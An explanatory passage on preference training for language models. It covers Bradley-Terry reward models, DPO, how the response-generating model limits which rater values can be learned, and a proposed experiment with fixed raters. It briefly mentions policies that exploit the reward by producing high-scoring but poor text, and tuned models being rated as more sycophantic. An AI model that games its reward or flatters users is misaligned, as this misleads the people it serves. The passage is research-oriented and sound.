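# Varying the Response-Generating Model in Preference Collection While Keeping the Raters Fixed

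## How model-written responses enter preference training

Preference training adjusts a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, using people's choices between responses. A person reads two or more responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices and use them to make the model more likely to write the kind of response that people chose. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern form of RLHF to two groups that in 2011 independently proposed inferring an agent's goal from comparisons between behaviours. Earlier work had relied on a numerical reward.

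A language model usually writes the responses that raters choose between, so their choices depend on both what they value and which responses the model generated.

### From a prompt to a tuned model

Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual pipeline, which begins with a model that can already follow instructions. Developers collect comparisons, fit a scoring model to them, and then tune the language model to get high scores.

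*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) studies how much people's preferences vary and how little model responses do. It gives the example of a user who writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, while others would want a secular one about grief taking time.

To collect a comparison on this prompt, developers need candidate replies. A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens, so two runs on the same prompt usually produce different replies. The *response source* is the model that generates the candidates, together with its sampling settings and its prompt. The *candidate set* is the two or more replies that a rater sees side by side.

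Next, a group of people called the *rater pool* choose which reply they prefer, though much of the research uses an AI judge instead. Some interfaces let raters record how strongly they prefer one reply, but developers commonly reduce the answer to a winner and a loser before training.

A *reward model* then learns to give each response a score that fits the choices. The dominant way of doing this assumes the Bradley-Terry model, under which the chance that a rater prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ on prompt $x$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

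$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal scores mean an even split. A lead of one point means that the higher-scoring response wins about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the observed choices most probable, which amounts to minimising the average, over all comparisons, of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

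where $y^+$ is the winner and $y^-$ the loser. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing, because only differences enter. If 60 of 100 raters prefer the secular reply to the religious one, the best fit puts the secular reply ahead by log(60/40), or about 0.41. That number records how the pool divided, with no trace of who wanted what.

In the last step developers tune the language model, now under the name of the *policy*, to write responses with high scores. They also penalise it for drifting from a *reference policy*, usually a copy of the model from before this stage, since a policy that chases the score without restraint tends to find text that scores well and reads badly. In symbols, the policy $\pi$ maximises

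$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution has moved from another. A larger β allows more movement. (Many works, Lambert's textbook among them, attach β to the penalty instead, and there a larger β means less movement.) The solution has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

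Tuning reweights the replies that the reference policy already produces. Suppose the reference policy gives a religious reply one time in a hundred, and this reply scores three points higher than the secular one after both scores are multiplied by β. Tuning then raises the religious reply's odds about twentyfold, and its share rises from 1% to roughly 17%. If its share had started at zero, tuning would have left it there.

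Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Turn the last formula around and the reward becomes $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so developers can put the policy's own probabilities into the Bradley-Terry loss and train on the pairs directly:

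$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

DPO skips a model, then, but it still learns from a winner and a loser that some response source wrote.

### Where the candidates come from

The easiest way to vary the candidates is to change the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) defines the adjustment as raising each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. At T = 1, the distribution stays as the model learned it. Higher values make it more uniform, and as T approaches zero, the model always picks its top token. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) gives a toy example with four possible tokens and raw scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At T = 0.5,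 the top token has an 87% chance and the last one 0.1%. At T = 2, their chances are 45% and 8%.

Other settings remove the least probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a chosen total probability, and sets the probability of the rest to zero. If the first word of a religious reply is among those removed, the model cannot start a reply with it.

Temperature affects how a model samples tokens, and more varied wording does not guarantee more varied outlooks. For example, a model can open a reply in many ways and still give a secular answer each time. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent relationship between temperature and the range of values in the responses.

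The candidate responses are most commonly several samples from a single model. Some datasets instead pair responses from models of different strength, and others use one prompt to produce the preferred response and another to produce the rejected one.

Researchers call data *on-policy* when the model being trained wrote the candidate responses and *off-policy* when other models wrote them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, distinguish this from whether training is online or offline, meaning whether new data keeps arriving or the dataset is fixed. In practice, researchers use "on-policy" loosely. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also applies it to pairs from a recent checkpoint (a saved version of the model from partway through training) and notes that some developers generate one such batch in advance and mix it with off-policy data, since keeping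 a judge available throughout training is expensive. Lambert extends the term further, to the current family of models.

The usual assumption is that on-policy candidates are best. Lambert's reason is that models differ in their writing patterns, so comparisons between responses from a closely related model are more reliable for the kinds of text the policy will produce as it is tuned. He concedes that the need for on-policy data is "not well documented". Part of the support is indirect and comes from reports on early versions of Claude and on Llama 2 that describe repeated rounds of training. The assumption also concerns how well the tuned model performs, which is a separate matter from whether it ends up with the raters' values. When a model supplies its own candidates, the raters can compare only responses it was already likely to write.

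### A preference that no choice can reveal

Suppose now that the model generating the responses gives only secular replies to the message about a loss. The rater sees two of them, one warm and clear and the other a little stiff.

Raters who wanted a secular reply and raters who wanted a religious one both pick the warm reply, because it is the better of the two on offer. If one rater pool were entirely devout and another entirely secular, and everyone judged this way, the two pools would produce identical datasets. Under the same training procedure, those datasets would produce the same reward model and the same policy. Hiring more raters, choosing them more representatively, or asking them to take more care would not help.

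This also follows from the loss function. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the secular replies and $d$ is the religious one, every loss term from this prompt contains the difference $r(s_1) - r(s_2)$, and none contains $r(d)$. A score of +10 for the religious reply therefore fits the choices exactly as well as a score of −10.

A real reward model will still score the religious reply, because it is a neural network that extrapolates from other prompts and from what it learned before preference training. That score may even be right, but it does not come from the raters' choices on this prompt. Choices between secular replies can weakly reflect the missing preference if, for example, one reply mentions ritual and devout raters lean towards it, but not if the replies differ only in warmth. Raters could state the preference directly in comments or a reply of their own, but they cannot do so by choosing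 between the candidates.

Lambert makes a milder version of the point about preference data in general, saying that the chosen answer is often just better than the alternatives shown and not necessarily correct in any wider sense.

### Would other candidates have taught the same values?

An experiment could test whether training would arrive at the same values if the same people judged different candidate responses to the same prompts.

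Given enough data, the raters' preferences can arguably be recovered whichever model writes the responses. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that if some set of scores reproduces the raters' preferences exactly in the Bradley-Terry form, minimising the loss recovers those preferences for the pairs that occur in the data. The response source determines how often each pair comes up, and frequent pairs weigh more heavily in the loss. But these weights don't change where the minimum lies when a single set of scores fits every pair perfectly.

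On this view, the source of the responses changes how many comparisons are needed. Pukdee and colleagues identify two factors that affect this number. The first is the margin, or the gap between two responses' true scores. When the gap is wide, even rough estimates of the scores can rank the two correctly. The second is connectivity, or how well the comparisons link the responses to one another. The religious and secular replies need never be compared directly, provided that each has been compared with some third reply often enough. In a synthetic test with 16 items, the researchers varied the losing responses from very easy to very hard to beat. Both extremes produced poorly connected data, which was reliably associated with poor accuracy.

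They also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and evaluated them all on one test set, labelled by another reward model rather than by people. Accuracy ranged from 74% to 82%, and margin and connectivity together helped explain the differences. But the datasets differ in their prompts and raters as well as their responses, so the spread cannot be attributed to the response source alone.

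*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), by the same three researchers, studies a common recipe in which a model writes N responses and the best of them becomes the winner. In the simplest version, where the loser is an independent draw from the same model, the fitted reward always keeps the true ranking, but the gaps between scores depend on N and on the source model. When each single response is rare, a reply's score is close to (N − 1) log F, where F is the share of the source's responses that the reply beats. With N = 4, replies that beat 50% and 90% of the source's responses are about 1.8 points apart. With a different source, the same two replies might beat 60% and 70% of responses, and the gap would shrink to about 0.5. The raters' opinions and the order of the replies are the same in both cases, but the tuned policy depends on the size of the gap, so it would move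 by a different amount. The result assumes one true ranking and a judge who always finds the best response, so it doesn't cover raters who disagree, for example about religion.

Other work, by contrast, holds that the response source affects *what* is learned. Zhang and colleagues cite decades of survey research, which has found that the options on a questionnaire can strongly shape the conclusions drawn about a population. If someone wants a mamey (a tropical fruit) but is offered only an apple or a banana, their answer won't mention mameys. Zhang and colleagues argue that current models are similar enough to make this a common problem, and their experiments provide evidence on how often it occurs. Zhao and colleagues describe a similar limit for training on fixed preference data, which provides supervision only on the comparisons that were collected.

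The two views are compatible when a source never writes a religious reply, because the recovery theorem covers only pairs that occur in the data. They differ over sources that rarely write one. If one reply in a hundred is religious and the developers draw two at random, about 20 candidate sets in 1,000 will contain one of each kind, so collecting more data is enough. If only one reply in ten thousand is religious, they need about 5,000 candidate sets to expect a single mixed pair. More data would still solve the problem in principle, but hardly anyone would pay for it.

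The Bradley-Terry assumption is also disputed. A pool of people who want different things may not satisfy it, even if each person does individually. In that case no single set of scores fits every pair, and the fitted reward is a compromise that weights each pair by how often it appeared. The response source determines those frequencies, and there is a proof that the fitted reward can depend on the source as a result.

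## The experimental design and what it can measure

To measure how much the response source matters in practice, researchers would have to change only the source. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, divide preference data into distributions of prompts, responses to each prompt, and raters' choices between responses. The experiment described here changes only the distribution of responses. Kim and colleagues are more concerned with the choices. They treat prompts and responses as well understood and controllable, and argue that human preferences stay noisy however much data developers collect. That emphasis makes sense for training a policy that can withstand bad labels, but developers who fully control the responses can still pick a source that hides part of what raters want.

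### Running the comparison

The experiment starts with a fixed list of prompts, written before anyone sees a response. Each response source generates the same number of candidates for every prompt. This design doesn't suit long conversations, because what people write next depends on the reply they have just read, so the prompts would soon differ between sources.

Suppose there are 2,000 prompts and two models, and each model writes two replies per prompt. The researchers recruit 400 raters and randomly assign half of them to each model. Every rater judges 50 pairs, so each model's replies get 10,000 comparisons, or five per pair. All the raters follow the same instructions, see the two replies in random order, and don't know which model wrote them. Random assignment makes the two groups of raters alike on average, in their values and in everything else, so a difference between the datasets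 that is too large to be chance must come from the responses.

Alternatively, every rater can judge pairs from both sources. Differences between people then largely cancel out, and the same number of comparisons gives a more precise answer. However, one judgment can affect the next, since someone who has just read a religious reply may wish for one in the next pair. Researchers can limit this by shuffling the order and never showing a rater the same prompt twice. Half the raters would see source 1 on odd-numbered prompts and source 2 on even-numbered ones, and the other half would see the reverse. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on building preference data for reward models, describes a similar precaution, in which the same annotators tried three labelling procedures on three separate subsets of the data so that they could not rely on memory of their earlier answers.

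Keeping the number of comparisons equal is hard because developers usually discard some. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) dropped every comparison in which the rater gave the weakest available preference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tests models only on pairs where the rater called one reply much better, because milder preferences were less consistent when people judged the same pair again. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected three to five annotations per pair and excluded pairs on which even the three closest annotations were far apart.

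These rules produce cleaner data, but they would distort this experiment. They would discard more comparisons from a source that writes near-identical replies than from one that writes contrasting replies. Filtering out disagreement would also remove the pairs on which devout and secular raters split. It is safer to keep every comparison and count a tie as half a win for each reply.

The researchers then train one reward model per source, with the same settings and the same starting weights (which can have leanings of their own). They use each reward model to tune a copy of the same starting policy on the same prompts. The source can affect the gaps between scores, as in the best-of-N result, so one policy may move further from the reference policy than the other even with the same penalty β for doing so. Chance also affects the distance. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning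 Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that runs with the same penalty but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the original model. For some experiments, they adjusted the penalty during training to reach a chosen distance.

Both comparisons are worth running. Fixing β gives the result a developer would get by changing only the source. Fixing the distance helps separate policies that moved in different directions from policies that moved the same way by different amounts.

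### Choosing the sources

The most obvious comparison is between two models. Researchers could also compare one model before and after instruction tuning, the same model at two temperatures, a single model with a mixture of models, or an ordinary prompt with one that asks for replies that reflect different outlooks.

Developers already vary most of these things, though seldom as an experiment. For *Llama 2* (2023), raters compared replies from two variants of the model at varying temperatures, to maximise diversity. Wang and colleagues used 17 models and had two different ones answer each prompt. Bai and colleagues showed raters replies from an early assistant model, the same kind of model with a preference model selecting the best of (usually) 16 samples, and a succession of RLHF-tuned models.

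The Llama 2 procedure varies the model and the temperature together. If it produced a different reward model than a single variant at a single temperature would, nobody could tell which change was responsible. An experiment can separate the two effects by sampling from two models at the same two temperatures, which gives four sources.

Comparing existing datasets can't replace this experiment. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) trains reward models on PRISM and Community Alignment, which both aim for a culturally diverse set of raters. PRISM's responses came from 21 models, while Community Alignment's all came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using a sampling method meant to widen the range of stances. But the two datasets also differ in their raters, prompts and ways of recording preferences.

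Some contrasts are likely to reveal more about values than others. Changing the temperature may have little effect, going by Zhang and colleagues' results. Prompting for different outlooks targets the values directly, but it may also produce stilted replies with overt statements of perspective, and raters may react to that. A model without instruction tuning might write a wider range of replies, but many will ramble or ignore the question, so raters would mostly be judging basic competence.

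### What else changes with the source

Different models write replies of different length, style and quality, and raters respond to all of these. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much length alone can affect raters' choices. The researchers brought back 530 of the original PRISM raters to compare four models, two of which had been tuned on PRISM data. The tuned models' opening replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the untuned model. Each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds that a rater would choose a reply by 1.57. Adjusting for length considerably reduced the tuned models' advantage.

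The simplest way to control length is to limit it when the models write. PRISM asked every model to stay within about 50 words, although some ran over and had their replies cut off. Researchers can also generate more replies than they need and keep pairs whose lengths match across the sources.

Quality is harder to match. Bai and colleagues' final preference model scored replies from their early model lowest, best-of-16 samples higher, and replies from their RLHF-tuned models highest. Its accuracy in predicting the raters' choices fell in the same order, from 74% to 70% to 67%, because good replies are harder to tell apart. A source can therefore make the raters' task harder even when their choices still reveal all their values.

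The difference between the two responses in a pair matters separately from the average. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) converted each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measured how closely the two embeddings in a pair pointed in the same direction. Pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, whose responses come from one family of models, were much more alike than pairs in UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-generated preferences. Compared with training on a random sample of the same size, training on dissimilar pairs often helped the smallest reward model, with 350 million parameters, but made little difference to models with a billion or more. This suggests that having similar pairs does little harm to the larger models' accuracy on each dataset's own test pairs, but it doesn't show whether the models learned the same values.

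Matching replies by quality could remove much of the difference between the sources. If the researchers used an existing reward model to pick pairs of equal quality, and that model scored religious replies low, they would exclude good religious replies from the experiment. A separate group of people could instead rate each reply for clarity and accuracy, with instructions to ignore its outlook.

An experiment can report the source effect both with and without adjustment for length and style, and which one matters depends on the question. A developer choosing between two models gets their length and style along with everything else, so the unadjusted effect is the relevant one. If the question is whether raters can express their values through their judgments of a source's responses, differences in length are a nuisance and the adjusted effect is more useful.

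### Measuring the learned reward

The two reward models need to score the same set of responses. If source 1 wrote all of them, the reward model trained on source 1 would have an advantage, so the set should draw equally on both sources and include some responses from elsewhere, perhaps written by people.

Agreement is the share of pairs that both reward models put in the same order. For $N$ pairs of responses $(y_i, y_i')$ to prompts $x_i$,

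$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\operatorname{sign}\Delta_1(i) = \operatorname{sign}\Delta_2(i)\big], \qquad \Delta_k(i) = r_k(x_i,y_i) - r_k(x_i,y_i')$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the reward models trained on source 1 and source 2. Two unrelated reward models would agree on about half the pairs. If there are several responses per prompt, researchers can also rank them and compute a rank correlation within each prompt. With four responses there are six pairs, and if the reward models agree on five of them, agreement is 0.83 and Kendall's τ, a common rank correlation, is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Both measures compare scores only within a prompt, because their overall level is arbitrary.

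Accuracy measures only whether a reward model ranks responses in the right order, so it can miss a change in the size of the gaps between their scores. When Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels in four datasets, reward models still reached 79% to 95% of their best accuracy. But their predicted probabilities had moved towards 0.5, which means the gaps between scores had shrunk. Tuning responds to the size of these gaps, so the experiment should report average predicted probabilities as well as accuracy.

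To test whether a reward model favors a particular value, the researchers need pairs of replies that differ mainly in that value. For example, each pair might contain one religious and one secular reply of similar length and quality, and they would measure how often the reward model scores the religious reply higher.

Unlike agreement between the reward models, accuracy on each source's responses compares the models' predictions with what people chose. The researchers set aside some comparisons from each source and test both reward models on all of them. The useful comparison is between two reward models on the same test pairs, because one source's pairs may be harder. Suppose the reward model trained on source 2 predicts 68% of the choices on source 2's test pairs and the one trained on source 1 predicts only 60%. Then the model trained on source 1 either did not learn something that raters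 care about from the choices between source 1's replies, or could not apply what it had learned to unfamiliar text.

### Measuring the tuned policy

The most direct way to compare the policies is to ask the original raters which one they prefer. PRISM-X shows that this is feasible even after about two years. Its 530 participants returned that long after their first ratings, and 92% of them agreed that their original written statement of how an AI should behave still described what they wanted.

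An AI judge used in place of these people may be good enough to identify which policy wins overall, but much weaker at predicting which people it suits. Kirk, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o simulate each participant using that person's profile. When given the participant's own conversations with the four models, it picked their favourite model 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings of the same conversations agreed on the favourite 69% of the time. Across the whole group, the simulated rankings matched the human ones almost perfectly.

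Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same labellers who trained it, because the model may have learned to exploit quirks in how they work. In this experiment, the researchers want to measure the model's fit to those raters, among other things. But a win rate doesn't show why a model won. In PRISM-X, the two tuned models beat the untuned one, but an AI grader also rated them more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user.

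So the researchers should also sample many replies from each policy, measure what share express a given value, and have people check some of the classifications. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) uses a similar outcome, a Democratic agreement score, and tracks it across eleven mixtures of training data. For the message about a loss, the researchers would measure the share of replies that draw on faith.

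### How much of the difference is noise

Two reward models trained on exactly the same data will also disagree. Any source effect has to be larger than this noise floor.

*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) reports a test in which ten reward models, trained under identical conditions, scored responses from 1 to 20. The typical score varied between models with a standard deviation of about 2. Some of this variation came from some models giving consistently higher scores than others, which doesn't affect preferences. For the difference between two responses to the same prompt, the average variance was 2.37 on chat prompts and only 0.09 on reasoning prompts. Questions about grief or religion are more like chat than reasoning, so we should expect a fairly high noise floor in an experiment on values.

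Noise is also higher for unfamiliar responses. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that reward models trained on the same preferences tended to disagree on text unlike their training data, especially if they started from different pretrained models. If a source never writes a religious reply like the one in the example, the reward models from two training runs may score such a reply differently. So the researchers should measure the noise floor separately for each source, on the same test pairs they use for the outcome.

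They can do so by retraining every reward model and policy several times with new random seeds, which change, for example, the order of the training data. Researchers often skip this step. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that had been comparing training recipes without running the same one twice. When the team did repeat a recipe, the variation between runs was roughly twice the error bar they would usually quote. The new seeds need to apply to every stage of training. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* reruns every stage for each of three seeds, so that differences from an early stage carry through to the final model.

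Retraining with new seeds measures only the randomness of training. Different raters, or the same raters on another day, would have produced different data. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated some of their comparisons after three days and preferred the same reply 68% of the time. To account for this variation too, researchers can resample the existing data with replacement and retrain on the new sample.

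Researchers should resample whole raters rather than single comparisons, because one person's choices tend to resemble each other. At one stage of Bai and colleagues' project, roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of the data. Resampling individual comparisons would treat their choices as tens of thousands of independent opinions.

The most convincing check is to collect two datasets from the same source and measure how much the results differ. The Skywork researchers did something close to this before comparing their labelling procedures. They trained a reward model on each of the three subsets and found that performance differed by at most 0.6 points. The full procedure later gave a gain of 3.2 points, well above that difference. Showing annotators extra information about each task gave a gain of 1.1 points, which is less secure because it is closer to 0.6.

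### Why the experiment needs two rater pools

Because the experiment uses a single rater pool, it can show that the response-generating model changed the reward model, but not how much of the result is due to the raters' values. Measuring that would require a comparison with raters who hold different values.

In an invented example, the outcome is how often the reward model favours the religious reply. Most people in pool 1 are devout and most in pool 2 are secular. Source 1 writes almost only secular replies, while source 2 writes both kinds.

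| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool 1 (mostly devout) | 0.52 | 0.80 | +0.28 |
| Pool 2 (mostly secular) | 0.48 | 0.20 | −0.28 |
| Rater effect | 0.04 | 0.60 | |

The *source effect* is the change when only the source differs, and the *rater effect* is the change when only the pool differs. The source effect averages zero over the two pools, but the source still matters because the rater effect grows from 0.04 with source 1 to 0.60 with source 2. The choice of pool hardly matters with source 1, but with source 2 the devout and secular pools produce reward models with opposite preferences.

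The quantity that captures this is the *interaction*, or how much the rater effect changes with the source. If $Y_{g,s}$ is the outcome for pool $g$ and source $s$, then

$$\text{interaction} = (Y_{1,2} - Y_{2,2}) - (Y_{1,1} - Y_{2,1}) = 0.60 - 0.04 = 0.56$$

Suppose the researchers had recruited only the devout pool and seen the outcome rise from 0.52 to 0.80 with source 2. Source 2 might have let these raters express their faith, or it might write unusually good religious replies that everyone likes. In the second case, the secular pool's outcome would also rise, say from 0.48 to 0.76. The rater effect would then be 0.04 with either source, and the interaction would be zero. Both explanations fit the devout pool's results, so the researchers would need the secular pool to distinguish them.

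These numbers need to be compared with the variation between repeated runs. If the outcome has a standard deviation of 0.05 across runs, and the researchers do five runs for each combination of pool and source, the standard error is $0.05\sqrt{2/5}$, or about 0.03, for a difference between two cells of the table, and $0.05\sqrt{4/5}$, or about 0.045, for the interaction. An interaction of 0.56 is many times its standard error, but a rater effect of 0.04 could easily be due to chance.

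Real rater effects may be much smaller than 0.60. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) compares models tuned on feedback from different groups of people. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher with feedback from liberal raters than from conservative raters, and toxicity scores were 0.035 lower with feedback from women than from men. Both differences were statistically significant. These results show that raters' values can affect a tuned model, but not whether the differences would have been larger with another response source.

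Researchers should form the pools from a survey that raters complete before they see any responses. Within each pool, they can randomly assign raters to sources, but they can't randomly assign whether a rater is devout. The pools may also differ in age, country or education, so a rater effect is a difference between the pools and not necessarily the effect of religion.

### PRISM as a partial version

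PRISM comes close to varying the response source while keeping the human raters fixed, although that was not its purpose. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, most of whom held six conversations each. In the first turn, participants wrote a prompt and saw replies from up to four models, picked at random from a pool of 21. They rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a hidden score from 1 to 100. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, and participants rated two samples from it in every later turn. Some models had a default temperature of zero, which would have produced two nearly identical replies, so the researchers raised it to 1.

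The same raters judged replies from several models in the opening turn and from a single model in later turns. After the switch, the average score rose and the range of scores within a turn narrowed. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues expected this because two samples from one model are more alike in style and content than replies from different models.

But other things changed along with the source after the opening turn. Later prompts were follow-ups. Later responses came from a model the participant had already picked as the best, which is enough to explain higher scores, and devout and secular participants may have picked different models. Everyone saw the mixture before the single model, so tiredness or practice could also have affected the scores.

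The number of replies also fell from four to two, which would narrow the range of scores even if the source had stayed the same. If scores were independent draws from the same normal distribution, the expected gap between the highest and lowest would be 2.06 standard deviations with four replies and 1.13 with two.

Drawing all four replies from one randomly chosen model, for a random half of the opening prompts, would have fixed most of this with little change to the procedure. PRISM's opening turns do contain some useful random variation, because chance largely determined which models appeared together. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) uses this variation to study whether the other replies on offer affect a rater's choice.

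### How far human studies have gone

A literature search in December 2026 found no study that used human raters and carried the full design through to a trained policy, though several have run parts of it.

Ziegler and colleagues came close to this design in 2019. They trained some models on human choices between samples from the original language model, and others on choices between samples from the policy, collected as it learned. Both used the same number of labels and raters from the same company. On two writing-style tasks, with 5,000 labels, raters liked the resulting policies about equally. On summaries, with 60,000 labels, they preferred the policy trained on its own recent outputs 64% of the time for Reddit posts and 65% for news articles (the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit).

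The summary result may be partly due to noise. In the same set of comparisons, a policy trained on 60,000 labels beat one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time on Reddit posts, and it is hard to see why doubling the data would make a policy worse. Ziegler and colleagues say that training runs varied considerably and that repeating them with human raters was expensive. Quality control was also harder when labels had to be collected during training, so people may have rated more carefully in one condition than in the other.

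Bai and colleagues ran a larger comparison in 2022. They trained two policies with identical settings on datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One dataset contained only replies from their early model, and the other drew equally on the early model, the best-of-16 samples and the RLHF-tuned models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. However, the workforce changed during the project, and each dataset had its own prompts. The comparison also measured helpfulness, and a mixture that includes better replies could make a policy more helpful without revealing anything new about what raters value.

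PRISM-X has the original raters judge the tuned models, a final stage that most studies lack. But both tuned models learned from the same PRISM responses, so the source of the responses did not vary.

Studies with an AI judge have gone further. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) and *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) each describe experiments in which one automated judge labels candidate responses from different sources, and the researchers then tune policies on those labels. This keeps the judge constant, but a single judge amounts to a single rater pool, so neither study can measure a rater effect or an interaction.

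Cost doesn't fully explain the gap. With the invented numbers from earlier, two pools and two sources would need 40,000 human judgments to train the reward models, plus a smaller number to compare the policies. Wang and colleagues collected at least three judgments for each of more than 40,000 pairs, or more than 120,000 in total. Repeated runs would also need fewer new labels than they did for Ziegler and colleagues, who had to collect fresh ones whenever they retrained a policy on its own outputs. When the sources are fixed in advance, researchers can collect the labels once and reuse them for every seed.

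## Whether the same raters give the same judgments

Using the same raters throughout an experiment doesn't guarantee that they would make the same choice between two given replies regardless of what else they had read, or that a reward model would learn the same values from their choices.

In the earlier example, 100 raters split 60 to 40 in favour of a secular reply to the message about a loss. A new response source might lead to a reward model that scores the religious reply higher. This could happen because the other candidates changed how some raters judged these two replies. It could also happen if every rater's preferences stayed the same but the reward model estimated them incorrectly because the candidate sets had a different make-up. Both would count as a source effect. Mathematical work on preference learning usually treats the share of raters who prefer one reply to another as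 a fixed number, which rules out the first explanation.

### How other options affect a choice

The formal version of this assumption is *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, define it as a constant ratio. For any two replies A and B, and any two candidate sets S and T that contain both,

$$\frac{P(A \mid S)}{P(B \mid S)} = \frac{P(A \mid T)}{P(B \mid T)}$$

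The Bradley-Terry model assumes that if reply A wins twice as often as reply B when the two appear alone, A will still win twice as often as B when a third reply is added. The model's usual extension to longer lists makes each reply's chance of winning proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reply's score, so the ratio between two replies' chances depends only on their own scores.

People often violate the condition. *Deviations of rational choice* (Kruis, Maris and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which one group chose between six dollars and a nice pen, and 64% took the money. A second group could also choose a plain pen. Only 2% chose it, but the share choosing the nice pen rose from 36% to 46%. This is the *decoy effect*, in which an inferior option makes the option it resembles more attractive. A clumsy religious reply might likewise make a well-written religious reply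 more attractive to raters.

In the *compromise effect*, people choose an option more often when it falls between two extremes. People in another experiment split about evenly between a cheap, basic camera and a mid-range one. When the choice also included a third, expensive camera, about half chose the mid-range camera and about a quarter chose each of the others.

The *similarity effect* reduces how often people choose options that resemble each other. Suppose someone picks a Debussy recording over a Beethoven symphony three times in five, and is indifferent between two recordings of that symphony. If all three are offered, independence of irrelevant alternatives implies that Debussy's share falls to 3/7, so a Beethoven recording becomes the more likely choice. It is far more plausible that Debussy keeps its 3/5 and the two Beethoven recordings share the rest, and experiments with a similar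 format support this.

These effects differ in whether they show that anyone's preferences changed. Fixed preferences cannot explain the decoy effect, because if preferences are fixed, a new option can only take choices away from the existing ones. They could explain the camera result only if at least a quarter of people ranked the mid-range camera last. Fixed preferences are enough to produce the similarity effect, for example if 60% of people love Debussy and 40% love Beethoven.

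All three effects need at least three options, so when raters only ever see two replies, no third reply in the set can act as a decoy. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Ugander (2017), in *Comparison-Based Choices*, make the same point for people who always pick an option by its position on a scale, such as the second cheapest. Adding other options can change which of two they prefer only if they favour a position between the extremes, and a set of two has no such position.

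Even when raters compare responses in pairs, their memory of earlier responses could still affect their judgments. Noguchi and Stewart (2018), in *Multialternative Decision by Sampling*, describe a study that offered shoppers leaving a supermarket two lotteries, one with a likely prize of £0.50 and one with an unlikely prize of £1.50. Shoppers were more likely to choose the £1.50 lottery if more of the prices on their receipt fell between the two prizes. Similarly, a rater who has just read forty stiff secular replies may judge the next pair differently from one who has read forty warm ones.

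It is unclear how strongly any of this applies to chatbot replies. The classic experiments use consumer goods with a few simple attributes, and Noguchi and Stewart report that the effects weaken when people know the type of product well or have to decide quickly. Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp also warn in *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making* (2022) that a common way of measuring these effects has pitfalls.

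### Fixed preferences, different reward

Xu and colleagues show how much inferred values can change when raters' preferences stay the same. Suppose raters see two similar secular replies and one religious reply, and 60% of them want a secular reply but don't mind which. Their choices split 30%, 30% and 40%, so the fitted reward is higher for the religious reply than for either secular one by log(40/30), or about 0.29. If the raters had seen one reply of each kind, the secular reply would have had the higher reward, by 0.41.

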